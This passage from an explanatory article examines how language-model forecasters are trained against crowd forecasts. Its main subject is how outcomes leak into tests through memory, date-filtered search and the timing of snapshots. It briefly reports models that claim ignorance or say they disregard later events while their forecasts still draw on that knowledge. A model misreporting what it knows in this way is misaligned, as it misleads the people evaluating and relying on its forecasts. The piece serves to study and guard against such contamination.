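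Lee and colleagues suggest that a later forecast is most useful when it has moved far from the earlier one and is close to 0% or 100%, provided the crowd is well calibrated. But keeping only such questions can badly distort the labels. Suppose 100 events each have a 30% chance of happening by December. By June, 15 have happened, and the other 85 each have about an 18% chance left. The June labels for all 100 questions average 30%, as they should. Keeping only the labels near 0% or 100% would leave just the 15 questions that resolved Yes, so the average would be 100%.

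Good overall calibration is also not enough. If the later forecasts are 10 points too high on politics and 10 points too low on economics, the errors may cancel in a calibration test, but a model that can tell the subjects apart will learn both errors.

Learning from later forecasts resembles temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning method that Richard Sutton described in 1988. A program that predicts Saturday's weather each day moves the forecast it made on Monday toward Tuesday's, Tuesday's toward Wednesday's, and so on. Only the last forecast moves toward the actual weather. Over many weeks, the outcomes influence the Monday forecasts too.

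In temporal-difference learning, the program that is learning makes the later forecast itself. Lee and colleagues suggest a similar method for questions without a market, in which a model that has read another year of news can label the earlier question. The model needs the extra year of news because its forecast from the original date would add no information.

The method depends on outcomes at the end of the chain. A program that always answers 40% matches its own later forecasts, so training without outcomes would never change it. Small errors can also add up. If the crowd's forecasts on twenty-year questions fall by an average of one point a year until the questions resolve, the first forecast is on average 20 points too high, but a label taken one year later is still 19 points too high.

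### From fast questions to slow ones

All these corrections assume that what the trainer learns from resolved questions also holds for open ones. But resolved questions are rarely a random sample, because fast questions resolve first, and some close early because the event has already happened. If the crowd is too high by b₁ on fast questions and b₂ on slow ones, subtracting b₁ leaves an error of b₂ − b₁ on the slow ones. Subtracting 6 points improves the labels on slow questions only if the crowd is more than 3 points too high on them. If the crowd is 6 points too low on them, the correction doubles the error. The standard error of 0.020 in the first example does not account for this risk.

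Some differences between the resolved and open questions are easy to correct. Suppose a quarter of the 400 resolved questions are about politics, and the crowd's forecasts average 12 points too high on those and 4 points too high on the rest. The average error is 6 points. If three-quarters of the open questions are about politics, the trainer should give the resolved political questions three times their normal weight and the other resolved questions a third of theirs. The correction becomes 10 points, and the estimate falls from 34% to 30%. Its standard error rises to about 0.030, because it now relies mainly on the 100 political questions.

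Angelopoulos and colleagues show that such reweighting is valid if outcomes depend on the known features in the same way for resolved and open questions, and if the resolved questions include every kind of open question. The second condition fails for time to resolution, because questions that resolved within two years include no examples of questions that take thirty, and reweighting can't add any.

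The crowd's errors probably also vary with how long a question takes to resolve. A trader who pays 95 cents for a nearly certain contract that resolves in ten years earns about 5% over the decade, so if the exchange pays no interest, few people will push the price up to 99 cents. Witkowski and colleagues doubt that people on forecasting platforms would wait years for their reward. Both problems are small for questions that resolve quickly.

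The correction a market price needs can change with the time remaining, even over weeks. In Le's Kalshi data, the average recalibration slope rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 when more than a month remains. For finance markets, it is 0.82 with one to two days left and 1.42 with one to four weeks left. If a finance contract trades at 70 cents with one to four weeks left and the intercept is zero, the slope for that period would raise the forecast to 77%, but the slope for one to two days would lower it to 67%. If 77% is the true probability, using the wrong slope would add about 0.010 to the expected Brier score, while leaving the price alone would add about 0.005.

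Le puts everything over a month in a single category. The Kalshi trades run from July 2021 to the end of 2025, so we can learn little from them about questions that take five years to resolve and nothing about those that take twenty. The job training result covers nine years, but it concerns a single program and involved no crowd forecasts.

A trainer can test whether a correction also works on slower-resolving questions by fitting it on questions that resolved within three months and applying it to questions that took more than a year. If the correction fails on those questions, there is little reason to trust it over decades. If it works, the trainer can repeat the test with longer gaps as more questions resolve. Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of early signs that have predicted long-term results in several studies. A similar record of crowd errors, organized by subject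 and time left until resolution, would show which corrections are stable.

Such a test should follow every question that opened in a given year, including those still open. Suppose 900 of 1,000 questions have resolved, 36% of them Yes, and the crowd's average forecast for all 1,000 was 42%. The final share of Yes will be between 32.4% and 42.4%, depending on how the last 100 resolve, so the crowd's average could be anywhere from 9.6 points too high to 0.4 points too low.

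Another check can be made before the final outcomes are known. A crowd that uses its information well should not change its forecasts in a predictable direction. If its average forecast for a set of twenty-year questions falls from 40% to 37% in two years, the first forecasts were probably too high, unless news that affects many of the questions explains the fall. The average must include questions that resolved in the meantime, counted as 0% or 100%. Otherwise it can fall even when the crowd has made no mistake, as in the example with 100 events, where the forecasts on those still open fell from 30% to 18%. A stable average is weaker evidence that the first forecasts were right, because a crowd can hold the same wrong opinion for decades.

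### Questions that never resolve

For questions with no official answer, the trainer can still check whether forecasts follow the rules of probability and whether they drift over time, but neither check can detect a stable error that the whole crowd shares. The surrogate index does not solve this problem either. Athey and colleagues point out that surrogacy has no testable implications when no dataset contains the treatment, the early results and the final outcome together. If the final outcome never exists, the trainer also cannot learn how the early results predict it.

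The usual alternative is to replace the question with one that can resolve. A trainer could ask whether reading scores will rise faster in schools that use ChatGPT, instead of whether ChatGPT has had a positive impact on English education. Outcomes can then correct the crowd's forecasts about the scores, but they don't show how much the scores should count in judging whether the impact was positive.

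## How does a model come to know the answers to past questions?

Every method that learns from outcomes needs questions that have already resolved, and a language model may know their answers before the trainer asks. Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a vast collection of text. If that text runs to January 2025, it includes reports of what happened in 2024. A model that answers a question about the 2024 US presidential election with a forecast date of June 2024 may simply recall who won. A search tool can also reveal the answer by returning pages that someone wrote or edited after the forecast date. (The timing of a crowd forecast and the choice of questions can leak outcomes too, but those are separate problems.)

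A model can learn the answer to a question from pretraining text that doesn't contain the question. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, give the example of Kodak, whose share price rose by as much as 318% on July 29, 2020, the day after the company announced a government loan to make drug ingredients. They gave Meta's Llama 3.3 only the company's name, its stock ticker and the date, and allowed it to answer "unknown". The model assigned a probability of about 99.99% to a rise. If a researcher showed it the headline about the loan and asked for a forecast, the forecast would probably be excellent but reveal little about the model's judgment.

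Search engines' date filters let later information through in several ways. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for pages from before November 2021 on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. One result was a database from 2017 whose owners had kept adding launches through 2023. Another was a 2016 article whose text contained no later information, but a list of related articles on the page mentioned a launch in December 2023. For a question about new NATO members, a page that gave 2020 as its last update described Finland's entry in 2023. An omission can also reveal the answer. If a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 and lists no war, a model can infer that there was no war by 2024.

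### Why memory looks like skill at beating the crowd

Suppose the crowd gives each of ten events a 20% chance, and two of them happen. The crowd is perfectly calibrated, and nothing known at the time distinguished those two from the other eight. One model has no insight of its own and forecasts 25% for every event. A second model is identical, except that it has memorized that those two events happened and forecasts 90% for them.

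| | Crowd | Model without memory | Model that remembers the upsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the eight events that did not happen | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Forecast for the two upsets | 20% | 25% | 90% |
| Mean Brier score | 0.160 | 0.163 | 0.052 |
| Best weight in a blend with the crowd | | 0 | 1 |

Remembering the two upsets cuts the model's Brier score by two-thirds. If the model had instead remembered two of the events that did not happen, and answered 10% on them, its score would have improved only to 0.152. Memory improves the score most on questions where the outcome surprised the crowd, so a model that remembers outcomes seems to be good at spotting the crowd's mistakes.

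A filter that keeps only answers more accurate than the crowd's will discard the eight answers of 25% and keep the two answers of 90%, so every example that survives comes from memory. Halawi and colleagues' limit on disagreement with the crowd would reject an answer of 90%, but it would accept an answer that a vaguer memory had raised to 33%. The model would then train on reasoning that seems to justify going above the crowd, when it actually did so because it half remembered the result.

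The same memory distorts a blend, because a trainer who fits the weight on these ten questions will give all of it to the second model. On new questions, which the model cannot remember, it will answer 25% and do slightly worse than the crowd. A model that receives the crowd forecast as an input can also earn its reward by recalling which forecasts turned out wrong, so what looks like learning about crowd errors may be memory of particular events. A recalibration formula whose only input is the crowd forecast avoids this problem because it has no memory of events.

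Even a faint memory helps a great deal. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, assume that memory moves a forecast a fraction r of the way from the model's honest answer to the outcome. The remaining error is then 1 − r times the honest error, so the Brier score on that question improves by

r(2 − r) × (honest forecast − outcome)².

The model gets 75% of the benefit of perfect memory with r = 0.5, and 51% with r = 0.3. In the example, r = 0.5 means that memory raises the forecast for an upset from 25% to 62.5%.

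Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by training two copies of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on 95 million tokens (words or pieces of words) each. The training text was the same except that one copy's included news-style documents stating how certain forecasting questions had resolved, while the other's had those outcomes removed. A single document about a question improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01 compared with the second's, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the advantage was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted a larger gain on the hardest questions than they observed.

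One leaked document per question was therefore enough to match the low end of the advantage that *Foresight Arena* estimates a good forecaster would have over a busy market.

### Why stated cutoffs are unreliable

To keep a model from answering from memory, researchers usually test it only on questions that resolved after its stated knowledge cutoff. But *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers publish that date to warn users that the model's information may be out of date, not to guarantee that it knows nothing later. The date may cover only pretraining, with later training using newer conversations and ratings. A company's standing instructions to its chatbot can add still newer facts. Those for Anthropic's Claude reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November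 2024.

Paleka and colleagues also questioned a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. It answered that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15, which was not public until November 8. The model may have been trained on later news, or it may have guessed the date, since the press was already discussing a possible visit in October. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. A model's release date is a safer limit, provided the developer does not change the model or its instructions afterward.

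A model's detailed knowledge can also end well before its stated cutoff. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.3's accuracy on monthly US financial facts fell to the level of guessing for months after mid-2021, although Meta gives its cutoff as December 2023. Even so, 2022 is not a safe year for testing, because a model that cannot recall one month's exchange rate may still recall who won an election.

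### Measuring what a model remembers

The simplest way to test whether a model has memorized answers is to compare its scores on questions that resolved before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that models can score better on earlier questions without having memorized the answers. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorized the outcomes. To allow for differences in difficulty, they subtracted the model's Brier score on each question from the crowd's. Four of the five did significantly better relative to the crowd on the earlier questions than on the later ones, by as much as 0.061. A model's knowledge is more current a month after its cutoff than a year after it, and someone using the simple test could mistake this effect for memorization.

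Zhang and Stadie therefore look for a sudden change in performance at the model's cutoff, because memory of outcomes should stop abruptly there, whereas fresh knowledge should fade gradually. They also subtract the change in a comparison model with a different cutoff. If one model's advantage over the crowd shrinks by 0.08 between the 90 days before its cutoff and the 90 days after, and the comparison model's shrinks by 0.03 on the same questions, the estimated leakage is 0.05.

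They found such a jump in one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its advantage over forecasts that older OpenAI models had made in real time fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). Only 60 of the 399 questions had resolved before the cutoff. When GPT-5.5 was compared with models from other companies, the jump was smaller, at 0.034, and not significant.

The size of a jump is also hard to interpret. In the experiment with planted memories, the method estimated leakage of 0.052 when the true average was 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were No, so the model had also learned to lean toward No. This hurt its forecasts after the cutoff and made the jump larger.

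Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in five other models, but their test could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.05 or more. Leakage too small for the test to detect reliably could still account for a model's entire apparent advantage over the market.

Gao and colleagues instead measure memory event by event. They ask the question they asked about Kodak and add up the probabilities the model gives to "up" and "down". This total, which they call the lookahead propensity, is near one when the model answers with a direction and near zero when it answers "unknown". They then check whether the model's forecasts are more accurate where the propensity is higher, which would suggest that memory is helping.

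In one application, Llama 3.3 read news headlines and predicted stock returns for the next day. An increase of one standard deviation in the propensity strengthened the link between forecasts and returns by about a third. When the model predicted companies' investment from their earnings calls, the same increase strengthened the link between forecasts and investment by 12%. For dates after the model's cutoff, the propensity fell almost to zero and the effect disappeared. The test takes little computation and needs no comparison model, but it requires access to the probabilities behind the model's answer. It shows only that memory contributes and does not give a corrected score.

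The propensity is a good measure only if a model that answers "unknown" does not know the answer. Qian and colleagues tested this with 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, stock prices and interest rate decisions. They first asked for each fact as a multiple-choice question, then asked again with options that also let the model say whether it knew the answer or was guessing. They measured accuracy on 1,340 of the facts, excluding those a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. GPT-5 answered 76% of these correctly, compared with about 27% for guessing, but it claimed to know only 38% of all 2,226. For example, it said it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then correctly guessed $55.51.

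Removing the questions that a model claims to remember can leave many that it still answers from memory. When Qian and colleagues removed every fact GPT-5 claimed to know, it still correctly answered 75% of the remaining facts from the period its knowledge covers, compared with 33% of facts from after that period. Llama 3.3, which Gao and colleagues used, had the opposite problem. It was fairly reliable when it denied knowing a fact, but it claimed to know facts from as late as early 2023, even though its accuracy had fallen to the level of guessing for facts from well before then. Some of the recall that Gao and colleagues measured for those years may therefore have been the model claiming to know facts it did not know.

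### How much leaks through search

El Lahib and colleagues collected about 100 pages for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, using Google's filter to exclude anything from after the question opened. An AI judge found later information in a third of the pages. At least one page stated the answer outright for 41% of the questions, or 55% when the search used DuckDuckGo. Pages for older questions contained later information more often because they had more time to change. On Google, 46% of pages for questions from 2021 contained it, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

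El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on forecasts using 93 questions from 2025 for which Google had returned a page with the answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with only the clean ones and 0.108 with only those that leaked strongly. The last figure probably exaggerates the effect in normal use, because each question had about 5 strongly leaking pages and 74 clean ones, and a forecaster that read them all together might overlook the answer.

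Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, traced leaks into the forecasts themselves. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the model's written reasoning into separate factual claims.
2. Find the earliest date on which each claim could have been public knowledge.
3. Measure each claim's influence by asking the model to forecast with different subsets of the claims and averaging the change when the claim is added.
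4. Calculate the share of the total influence that comes from claims dated after the forecast date.

If three claims have influences of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and only the second contains later information, the leakage rate is 0.15/0.50, or 30%. Zhang and colleagues applied the method to 1,942 questions that resolved before every model's cutoff and 827 that resolved after.

| Model | No search, before cutoff | No search, after cutoff | Filtered search, before cutoff | Filtered search, after cutoff |
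|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 5.2% | 0.6% | 13.1% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.7% | 0.5% | 8.9% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 4.7% | 18.5% |

The models could not have learned in training the outcomes of questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so nearly all of the leakage in the last column must have come from search. Even when a researcher chooses recent questions to avoid leakage from training data, adding a date-filtered search can still badly contaminate the test.

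The rates without search probably understate the role of memory, because they are based only on what the model writes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told models to ignore later events and found that the models did so in over 98% of their written reasoning. Their forecasts were still more accurate than they should have been without knowledge of those events.

### An audit that found little leakage

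Alur and colleagues' audit of the AIA Forecaster is much more reassuring. They built an AI detector to flag search responses that contained later information, then checked 502 responses by hand. Of the 81 that the detector had flagged, 16 contained leaks, as did 9 of the 421 it had passed. They estimate that about 1.65% of all search results contained a leak.

They then tested how much this could have helped, using a version of the system without its final corrections, which had a Brier score of 0.1159 on ForecastBench questions. When they removed everything the detector had flagged, the score rose to 0.1161. In a harsher test, they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags, and the score rose to 0.1166. Both changes are below 1%.

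The search failures that Paleka and colleagues document look far worse. A search for Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January through September 2024, returned a page dated January 14 that highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced in October. A careful detector could catch that page, but other failures involve no later facts. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became world famous only during the pandemic. Each page may be old and accurate, but if the search engine ranks it highly because of later events, the ranking is still a clue to those events. Alur and colleagues' detector would probably miss this kind of leak.

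These findings are compatible. Paleka and colleagues chose their examples to show what can go wrong, not how often it does. Alur and colleagues used two large search providers and their own collection of news, while El Lahib and colleagues downloaded whole web pages found through public search engines. Leakage varies so much between search services that the audit supports the AIA Forecaster's score but provides little evidence about other systems.

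The audit also leaves some doubt about the AIA Forecaster. Even if only 1.65% of search results leak, a forecaster that reads 100 results has an 81% chance of seeing at least one leak, assuming the leaks are independent. The detector also missed 9 of the 25 leaks found by hand. Still, the larger change of 0.0007 is small compared with the 0.005 improvement from blending the system's forecasts with liquid market prices, although the audit and the blend used different questions.

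A small live test supports their conclusion. Alur and colleagues ran the system on open markets in August 2025, when no search could reveal the answers. On the 64 markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 and the market price scored 0.111 (lower is better). The sample is too small to show that the system was better than the market, but the system's accuracy did not fall sharply when leakage was impossible.

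### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to use only information from before the forecast date. Li and colleagues tested this with nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. Without the instruction, the models did much better on questions that had resolved before their cutoffs than on later ones. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed just 48% of the gap. The instruction worked best in business, where it closed 91%, and worst in politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Politics is also where Le found the largest errors in market prices, so anyone training a model to find crowd errors there would have to be especially careful that it isn't remembering the outcomes.

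The later questions may have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions whose outcomes were in neither model's training data, GPT-5.1 did slightly better (0.21 compared with 0.23). Some of DeepSeek's advantage may have come from training data about the weeks before each outcome rather than the outcome itself, but both count as leakage because the models were instructed to answer as of January 2023.

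Qian and colleagues obtained a similar result with GPT-5. When they prompted it to answer as if it were a past date, the share of facts it claimed to know fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%.

One possible explanation is that models are bad at working out when events happened. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, asked GPT-4.1 to sort historical events whose years it had already given correctly. It sorted 45% of the five-event lists correctly and none of the twenty-event lists. When models had to select items that met a condition before sorting them, most failures occurred during selection. GPT-5 did both tasks perfectly when it had enough time to reason. But in Li and colleagues' tests, models trained for extended reasoning benefited more than the others from knowledge they weren't supposed to use,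 so a better grasp of dates does not seem to solve the problem.

Zhang and colleagues added a second check. Their system dates every claim in a draft forecast, searches again when it finds later information, and writes the final forecast from approved claims only. On the older questions, this reduced the leakage rate with search from 4.7–13.1% to 0.8–1.8%. The Brier score worsened by 0.003 to 0.015, partly because the check removed illegitimate help. The model that writes the final forecast may still use its memory without stating a claim that anyone could check.

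### Choosing safer questions and sources

Using only questions from after the cutoff makes the model much less likely to remember the answers, but it leaves little data. The forecast date must also come after the cutoff, because otherwise the model may remember developments between the two dates. In December 2026, a model with a cutoff of January 2026 has about eleven months of usable history. If the trainer leaves a gap of two months after the cutoff and keeps the last three months for testing, six months remain. No training question can then take longer than six months to resolve, and many of the outcomes will share the same causes. When the trainer moves to a model with a later cutoff, some of the old questions become unusable.

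Models trained only on text from before a fixed date would make older questions usable again. But the developer has to train a separate model for each cutoff date and can use only documents with reliable dates. Qian and colleagues tested three families of such models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The models scored close to chance on facts from both before and after their cutoffs. They showed no sign of leakage, but they had learned too little to be useful forecasters.

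For search, El Lahib and colleagues recommend frozen collections of web pages saved before the outcome was known. Saved pages cannot contain later edits, but the forecaster can find only what the collector saved, which seriously handicapped the models in *FORECASTGYM*. Searching a frozen collection with a modern search engine also reintroduces hindsight, because later information influences how the engine ranks pages. Paleka and colleagues suggest using simple keyword matching or older ranking models instead, though these return less relevant results. Frozen collections also don't prevent a model from recalling outcomes it learned in training.

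Trainers could also keep only events that the model recalls poorly, such as those with a low lookahead propensity. However, a model may falsely deny remembering an event, as GPT-5 did. Filtering can also bias the remaining questions, because upsets often attract more coverage and are easier to remember. If the trainer in the earlier example removes the two remembered upsets, the eight remaining questions all have a crowd forecast of 20% and an outcome of No. A correction fitted to them would push 20% toward zero, although the crowd was right across all ten questions. It is safer to check the model's memory of whole topics or periods with factual questions, then select among them by features known before the outcome.

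### Training on questions that are still open

A trainer can avoid both memory and search leakage by asking the model about events that have not happened yet. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this every day. At 8 p.m., the system gives the model 500 questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall in a certain range. The model searches the live web and makes four forecasts per question, and the system stores them. The following evening, the system looks up the outcomes, rewards each forecast with its negative Brier score and updates the model.

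Han and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days. They then gave the original models and all the daily versions the same 500 new questions on the same day. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved over the eight days. But Han and colleagues did not block prediction markets from the search results, so the models may have improved partly by learning to look up the crowd forecast. They also did not compare the models' scores with the market's.

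The system discards questions when it cannot find an outcome by the next evening. It discarded 36% of them on average, so eight days produced only about 2,600 usable outcomes. The discarded questions may differ from the rest, since some concerned events that organizers had postponed or canceled.

The bigger drawback is that the questions must resolve almost immediately. If each round of training had to wait 42 days, the average time to resolution in Halawi and colleagues' collection, eight rounds would take about 11 months instead of eight days. A trainer could start new rounds without waiting, but the rewards would then be for answers from a much older version of the model.

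Chai and colleagues reward the quality of the model's research, which an AI judge can score before the outcome is known. They can therefore train on questions with any time horizon without waiting for them to resolve. The judge gives the lowest possible reward to any step that fabricates facts or contains a leaked outcome. But because the judge is never given the outcomes, the model can't learn from these rewards where the crowd tends to be wrong.

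## How can the timing of a crowd forecast reveal the outcome?

A crowd forecast can reveal the outcome even to a model that has not memorized it and has no search tool. Suppose a market on whether a government minister will leave office by June 30 opens on February 1.

| Date | Event | Market price |
|---|---|---|
| February 1 | The market opens | 20% |
| March 9 | No news | 20% |
| March 10 | The minister resigns | 20% in the morning, 99% in the evening |
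| March 13 | One day before official resolution | 99% |
| March 14 | The market officially resolves Yes | |
| June 30 | Scheduled closing date | |

If a dataset uses the price one day before each market resolved as the crowd's last forecast, it may include prices set after traders already knew the outcome. Here that price, from March 13, is 99%, which has a Brier score of 0.0001, compared with 0.64 for the price on March 9. Traders had read about the resignation three days before March 13 and were waiting only for official confirmation, so the 99% wasn't a prediction.

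The risk depends on the delay between an event and its official resolution, because a crowd forecast recorded in between may already reflect the outcome. Metaculus resolved its Starship question on the day of the launch, so even the last snapshot, at 73.4%, was a real forecast. On Polymarket, someone must first propose an answer, which others can dispute. Jia and colleagues trace the market on whether Donald Trump would win the 2024 presidential election, which settled at 13:32 UTC on November 6. The price 24 hours earlier came from the morning of Election Day, so it was still a forecast. But they also found 2,358 markets with disputed answers, and in 2,347 of them people traded within 24 hours after the dispute began, when an answer had already been proposed.

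### Inputs, targets and benchmarks

Whether the March 13 price is a mistake depends on how the trainer uses it.

A crowd forecast used as an input must not be newer than the forecast date. If the forecast date is March 9 and the prompt contains the later price of 99%, the model only has to copy it. Even a snapshot from the forecast date itself can be too late, since the price on March 10 was 20% in the morning and 99% in the evening. The Starship record that Halawi and colleagues print lists about 50 snapshots for April 18, ranging from 63% to 74%, without times. When a record contains only dates, the safest choice is the last snapshot from the day before the forecast date.

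A trainer may deliberately use a crowd forecast from after the forecast date as a training target, but a label of 99% from March 13 is practically the outcome. In an experiment that compares crowd forecasts with outcomes, many such labels will make the two seem more alike than they are.

A crowd forecast used as a benchmark must come from the same time as the model's information. A model that answers 20% on March 9 matches that day's market price exactly, but it would look very poor against the March 13 price. A benchmark that is too old, like the ten-day-old prices on ForecastBench, makes a model look better than it is. The matching date is the forecast date for a system that searches the news, and the knowledge cutoff or somewhat earlier for a model without search.

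Levy's question about the ceasefire between Israel and Iran had a market deadline of July 11, but its summary dates from October 6, 2025, which some readers took for leakage. Levy replied that the summary and the market price both came from the forecast date, so the model had no unfair advantage over the market. Levy is right, but because the deadline had passed almost three months earlier, a question like this tests whether a model can find out what happened rather than whether it can forecast.

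### Forecast dates that depend on the outcome

Even a snapshot from before the event can reveal the outcome through its date. Suppose a dataset contains questions about whether events will happen between January 1 and December 31, and its builder puts each forecast date halfway between opening and resolution. If an event happens on March 12 and the question resolves that day, the forecast date is February 5. If the event never happens, the forecast date is July 2. A model trained on these questions can learn to answer Yes whenever the forecast date is not July 2. It will be right almost every time without reading any news, but it will have learned nothing useful for new questions.

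Published datasets differ in how far they avoid this problem.

| Dataset | Forecast dates | What determines them |
|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues | Five dates at growing intervals after opening | Official closing date |
| Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (*TimeSeek*) | 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 99% of the market's life | Closing time |
| Jia and colleagues, trading histories | 20% and 50% of the market's life, and 24 hours before settlement | Settlement time |
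| Jia and colleagues, basketball | 24, 6 and 1 hours before the game | Actual start of the game |

Halawi and colleagues considered spacing their dates between opening and resolution, which would have given every question the same number of forecasts, but rejected the idea because it would leak information. Instead they used the official closing date. If a question closes D days after it opens, the kth forecast date comes

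(D − 1)^(k/5) days after opening.

For a question that stays open for 70 days, the average in their collection, this gives forecasts after about 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69 days. They then dropped any dates after the question resolved, which left 86% of the dates. The Starship question was due to stay open for 13 days but resolved after 3, so only the first two of its five dates remained.

Dropping those dates does not leak the outcome, because anyone forecasting on one of the remaining dates could see that the question was still open. However, the schedule allows forecast dates between an event and its official resolution, such as March 12 for the minister. By then, both the crowd and a model that searches the news could have found the answer. Including such dates makes both look more accurate and can hide some of the difference between them.

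A less obvious problem comes from how Halawi and colleagues average the scores. They average over each question's dates first, then over questions. Each of the Starship question's two forecasts therefore counts for half of that question's score, while each forecast on a question that stays open to the end counts for a fifth. Suppose 30% of events happen, always between the second and third forecast dates. On the first date, the forecast that gives the best average score is then

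(0.3 × 1/2) / (0.3 × 1/2 + 0.7 × 1/5) = 52%,

although the true probability is 30%. The effect in their data must be much smaller, since most dates remained, and it applies to the crowd's score as well as the system's. But a trainer who used this average as a loss would teach the model to exaggerate early forecasts of events that might happen soon. Giving every forecast the same weight avoids the problem.

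*TimeSeek* follows the rules for inputs and benchmarks but does not specify whether a market's closing time is the scheduled or the actual one. If it is the actual one, the forecast dates depend on the outcome whenever an event can close a market early. If it is the scheduled one, some late snapshots may have been taken after the event.

The same percentage of a market's life can also be a very different length of time in different markets. The markets in *TimeSeek* lasted between 2 and 337 days, so the last snapshot came about half an hour before closing in the shortest market and more than three days before in the longest. The search tool returned only pages from before the forecast date, while the price could reflect news from the same day. Some of the market's large advantage just before closing may therefore have come from traders who already knew the result.

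The trading histories in Jia and colleagues show this problem most clearly. The main text says the early snapshots cover the first 20% and 50% of trading, but an appendix defines these as shares of the time between a market's creation and its settlement. If the 20% snapshot comes 14 days after creation, the market must settle 56 days after the snapshot. When the scheduled end is much later than that, the market will settle early, which usually means Yes. The models' inputs included the time remaining, which could have helped them find this pattern. They probably did not exploit it, since none beat the latest price.

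The timing of the basketball snapshots is less likely to reveal the outcome because a game's starting time does not depend on who wins. The price's Brier score improved only from 0.205 a day before the game to 0.200 an hour before, and late news about the teams could explain that change.

### Averages and quoted prices

An average of the crowd's forecasts over the whole time a question is open also includes information about the outcome. The minister's market stood at 20% for 37 days and at 99% for the last 4, so its average was 28%. If nine-tenths of the trading came after the resignation, an average weighted by trades would be 91%. Nobody could have known either average on March 9, so neither is a valid input for a forecast made that day. Using either as a target or benchmark would mix forecasts with knowledge of the answer.

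Halawi and colleagues report Brier scores for whole platforms, such as 0.130 for Metaculus and 0.158 for Polymarket, averaged over every recorded crowd forecast. These averages describe the raw data but are not a fair benchmark for a model that answers on particular dates. For their main comparison, Halawi and colleagues correctly score the crowd and the system on the same forecast dates.

An average of crowd forecasts does not reveal the outcome if it stops at the forecast date. In their basketball study, Jia and colleagues calculated a separate average for each of the three snapshots, using only trades made before it and giving larger trades more weight.

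A crowd forecast can also reach the model through the text it reads. Levy checked 1,024 news summaries, two for each of 512 Polymarket questions, and found one that quoted the exact price at the forecast date and seven that gave a close figure. Another ten quoted old prices far from the price at that date. Levy counted the eight exact or close cases as leakage because the market price was the training target. In a test against outcomes, a price from before the forecast date would not be leakage, but the model could still use the crowd's judgment.

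Paleka and colleagues point out that a model can also borrow the crowd's forecast through pretraining. People on Manifold began betting in May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and they explained their reasons. A model that has read their discussion can repeat the crowd's view and appear to have reached it independently. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving models past market data openly and measuring how much they improve on it. If the prompt already contains the market price from the forecast date, an older price in an article adds little, but a newer one still leaks later information.

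### Questions that resolve early

The choice of questions can reveal outcomes even when every snapshot has the right date. Suppose a trainer collects resolved questions in July, including some that ask whether an event will happen by December. Such questions usually resolve that early only if the event has happened, so almost all the answers are Yes. Similar questions that will resolve No are still open, so they are missing from the collection.

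With other wording, a question that resolves early must have resolved No. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question appears in a test in 2025, the answer must be No.

Paleka and colleagues found such questions in published test sets. Halawi and colleagues' test questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. At least 3.8% of them had resolved early in a way that revealed the answer, including one that asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. In PROPHET, another set of past forecasting questions, the share was at least 10%.

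Even a few such questions can noticeably improve a forecaster's score. Suppose a forecaster would otherwise answer 40% on them but infers from the timing that the answer is Yes. Its Brier score on those questions falls from 0.36 to 0. If they make up 3.8% of the test, its overall score improves by 0.014, almost half of the 0.030 gap between Halawi and colleagues' system and the crowd. If they make up 10%, it improves by 0.036.

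A model can use this trick only if it has or can infer the date on which the test is taking place. Halawi and colleagues' prompts gave a past date as today's date, so their system probably did not benefit much. Paleka and colleagues also acknowledge having no proof that such flaws raised any published score.

The danger is greater in training, because the model can learn the pattern from the examples alone. If every question with a distant deadline resolved Yes in the training data, the model may learn to predict Yes whenever the deadline is distant. Halawi and colleagues trained only on questions that had resolved before June 1, 2023, so a question with a December 2023 deadline entered the training set if the event happened before June and was discarded if it did not.

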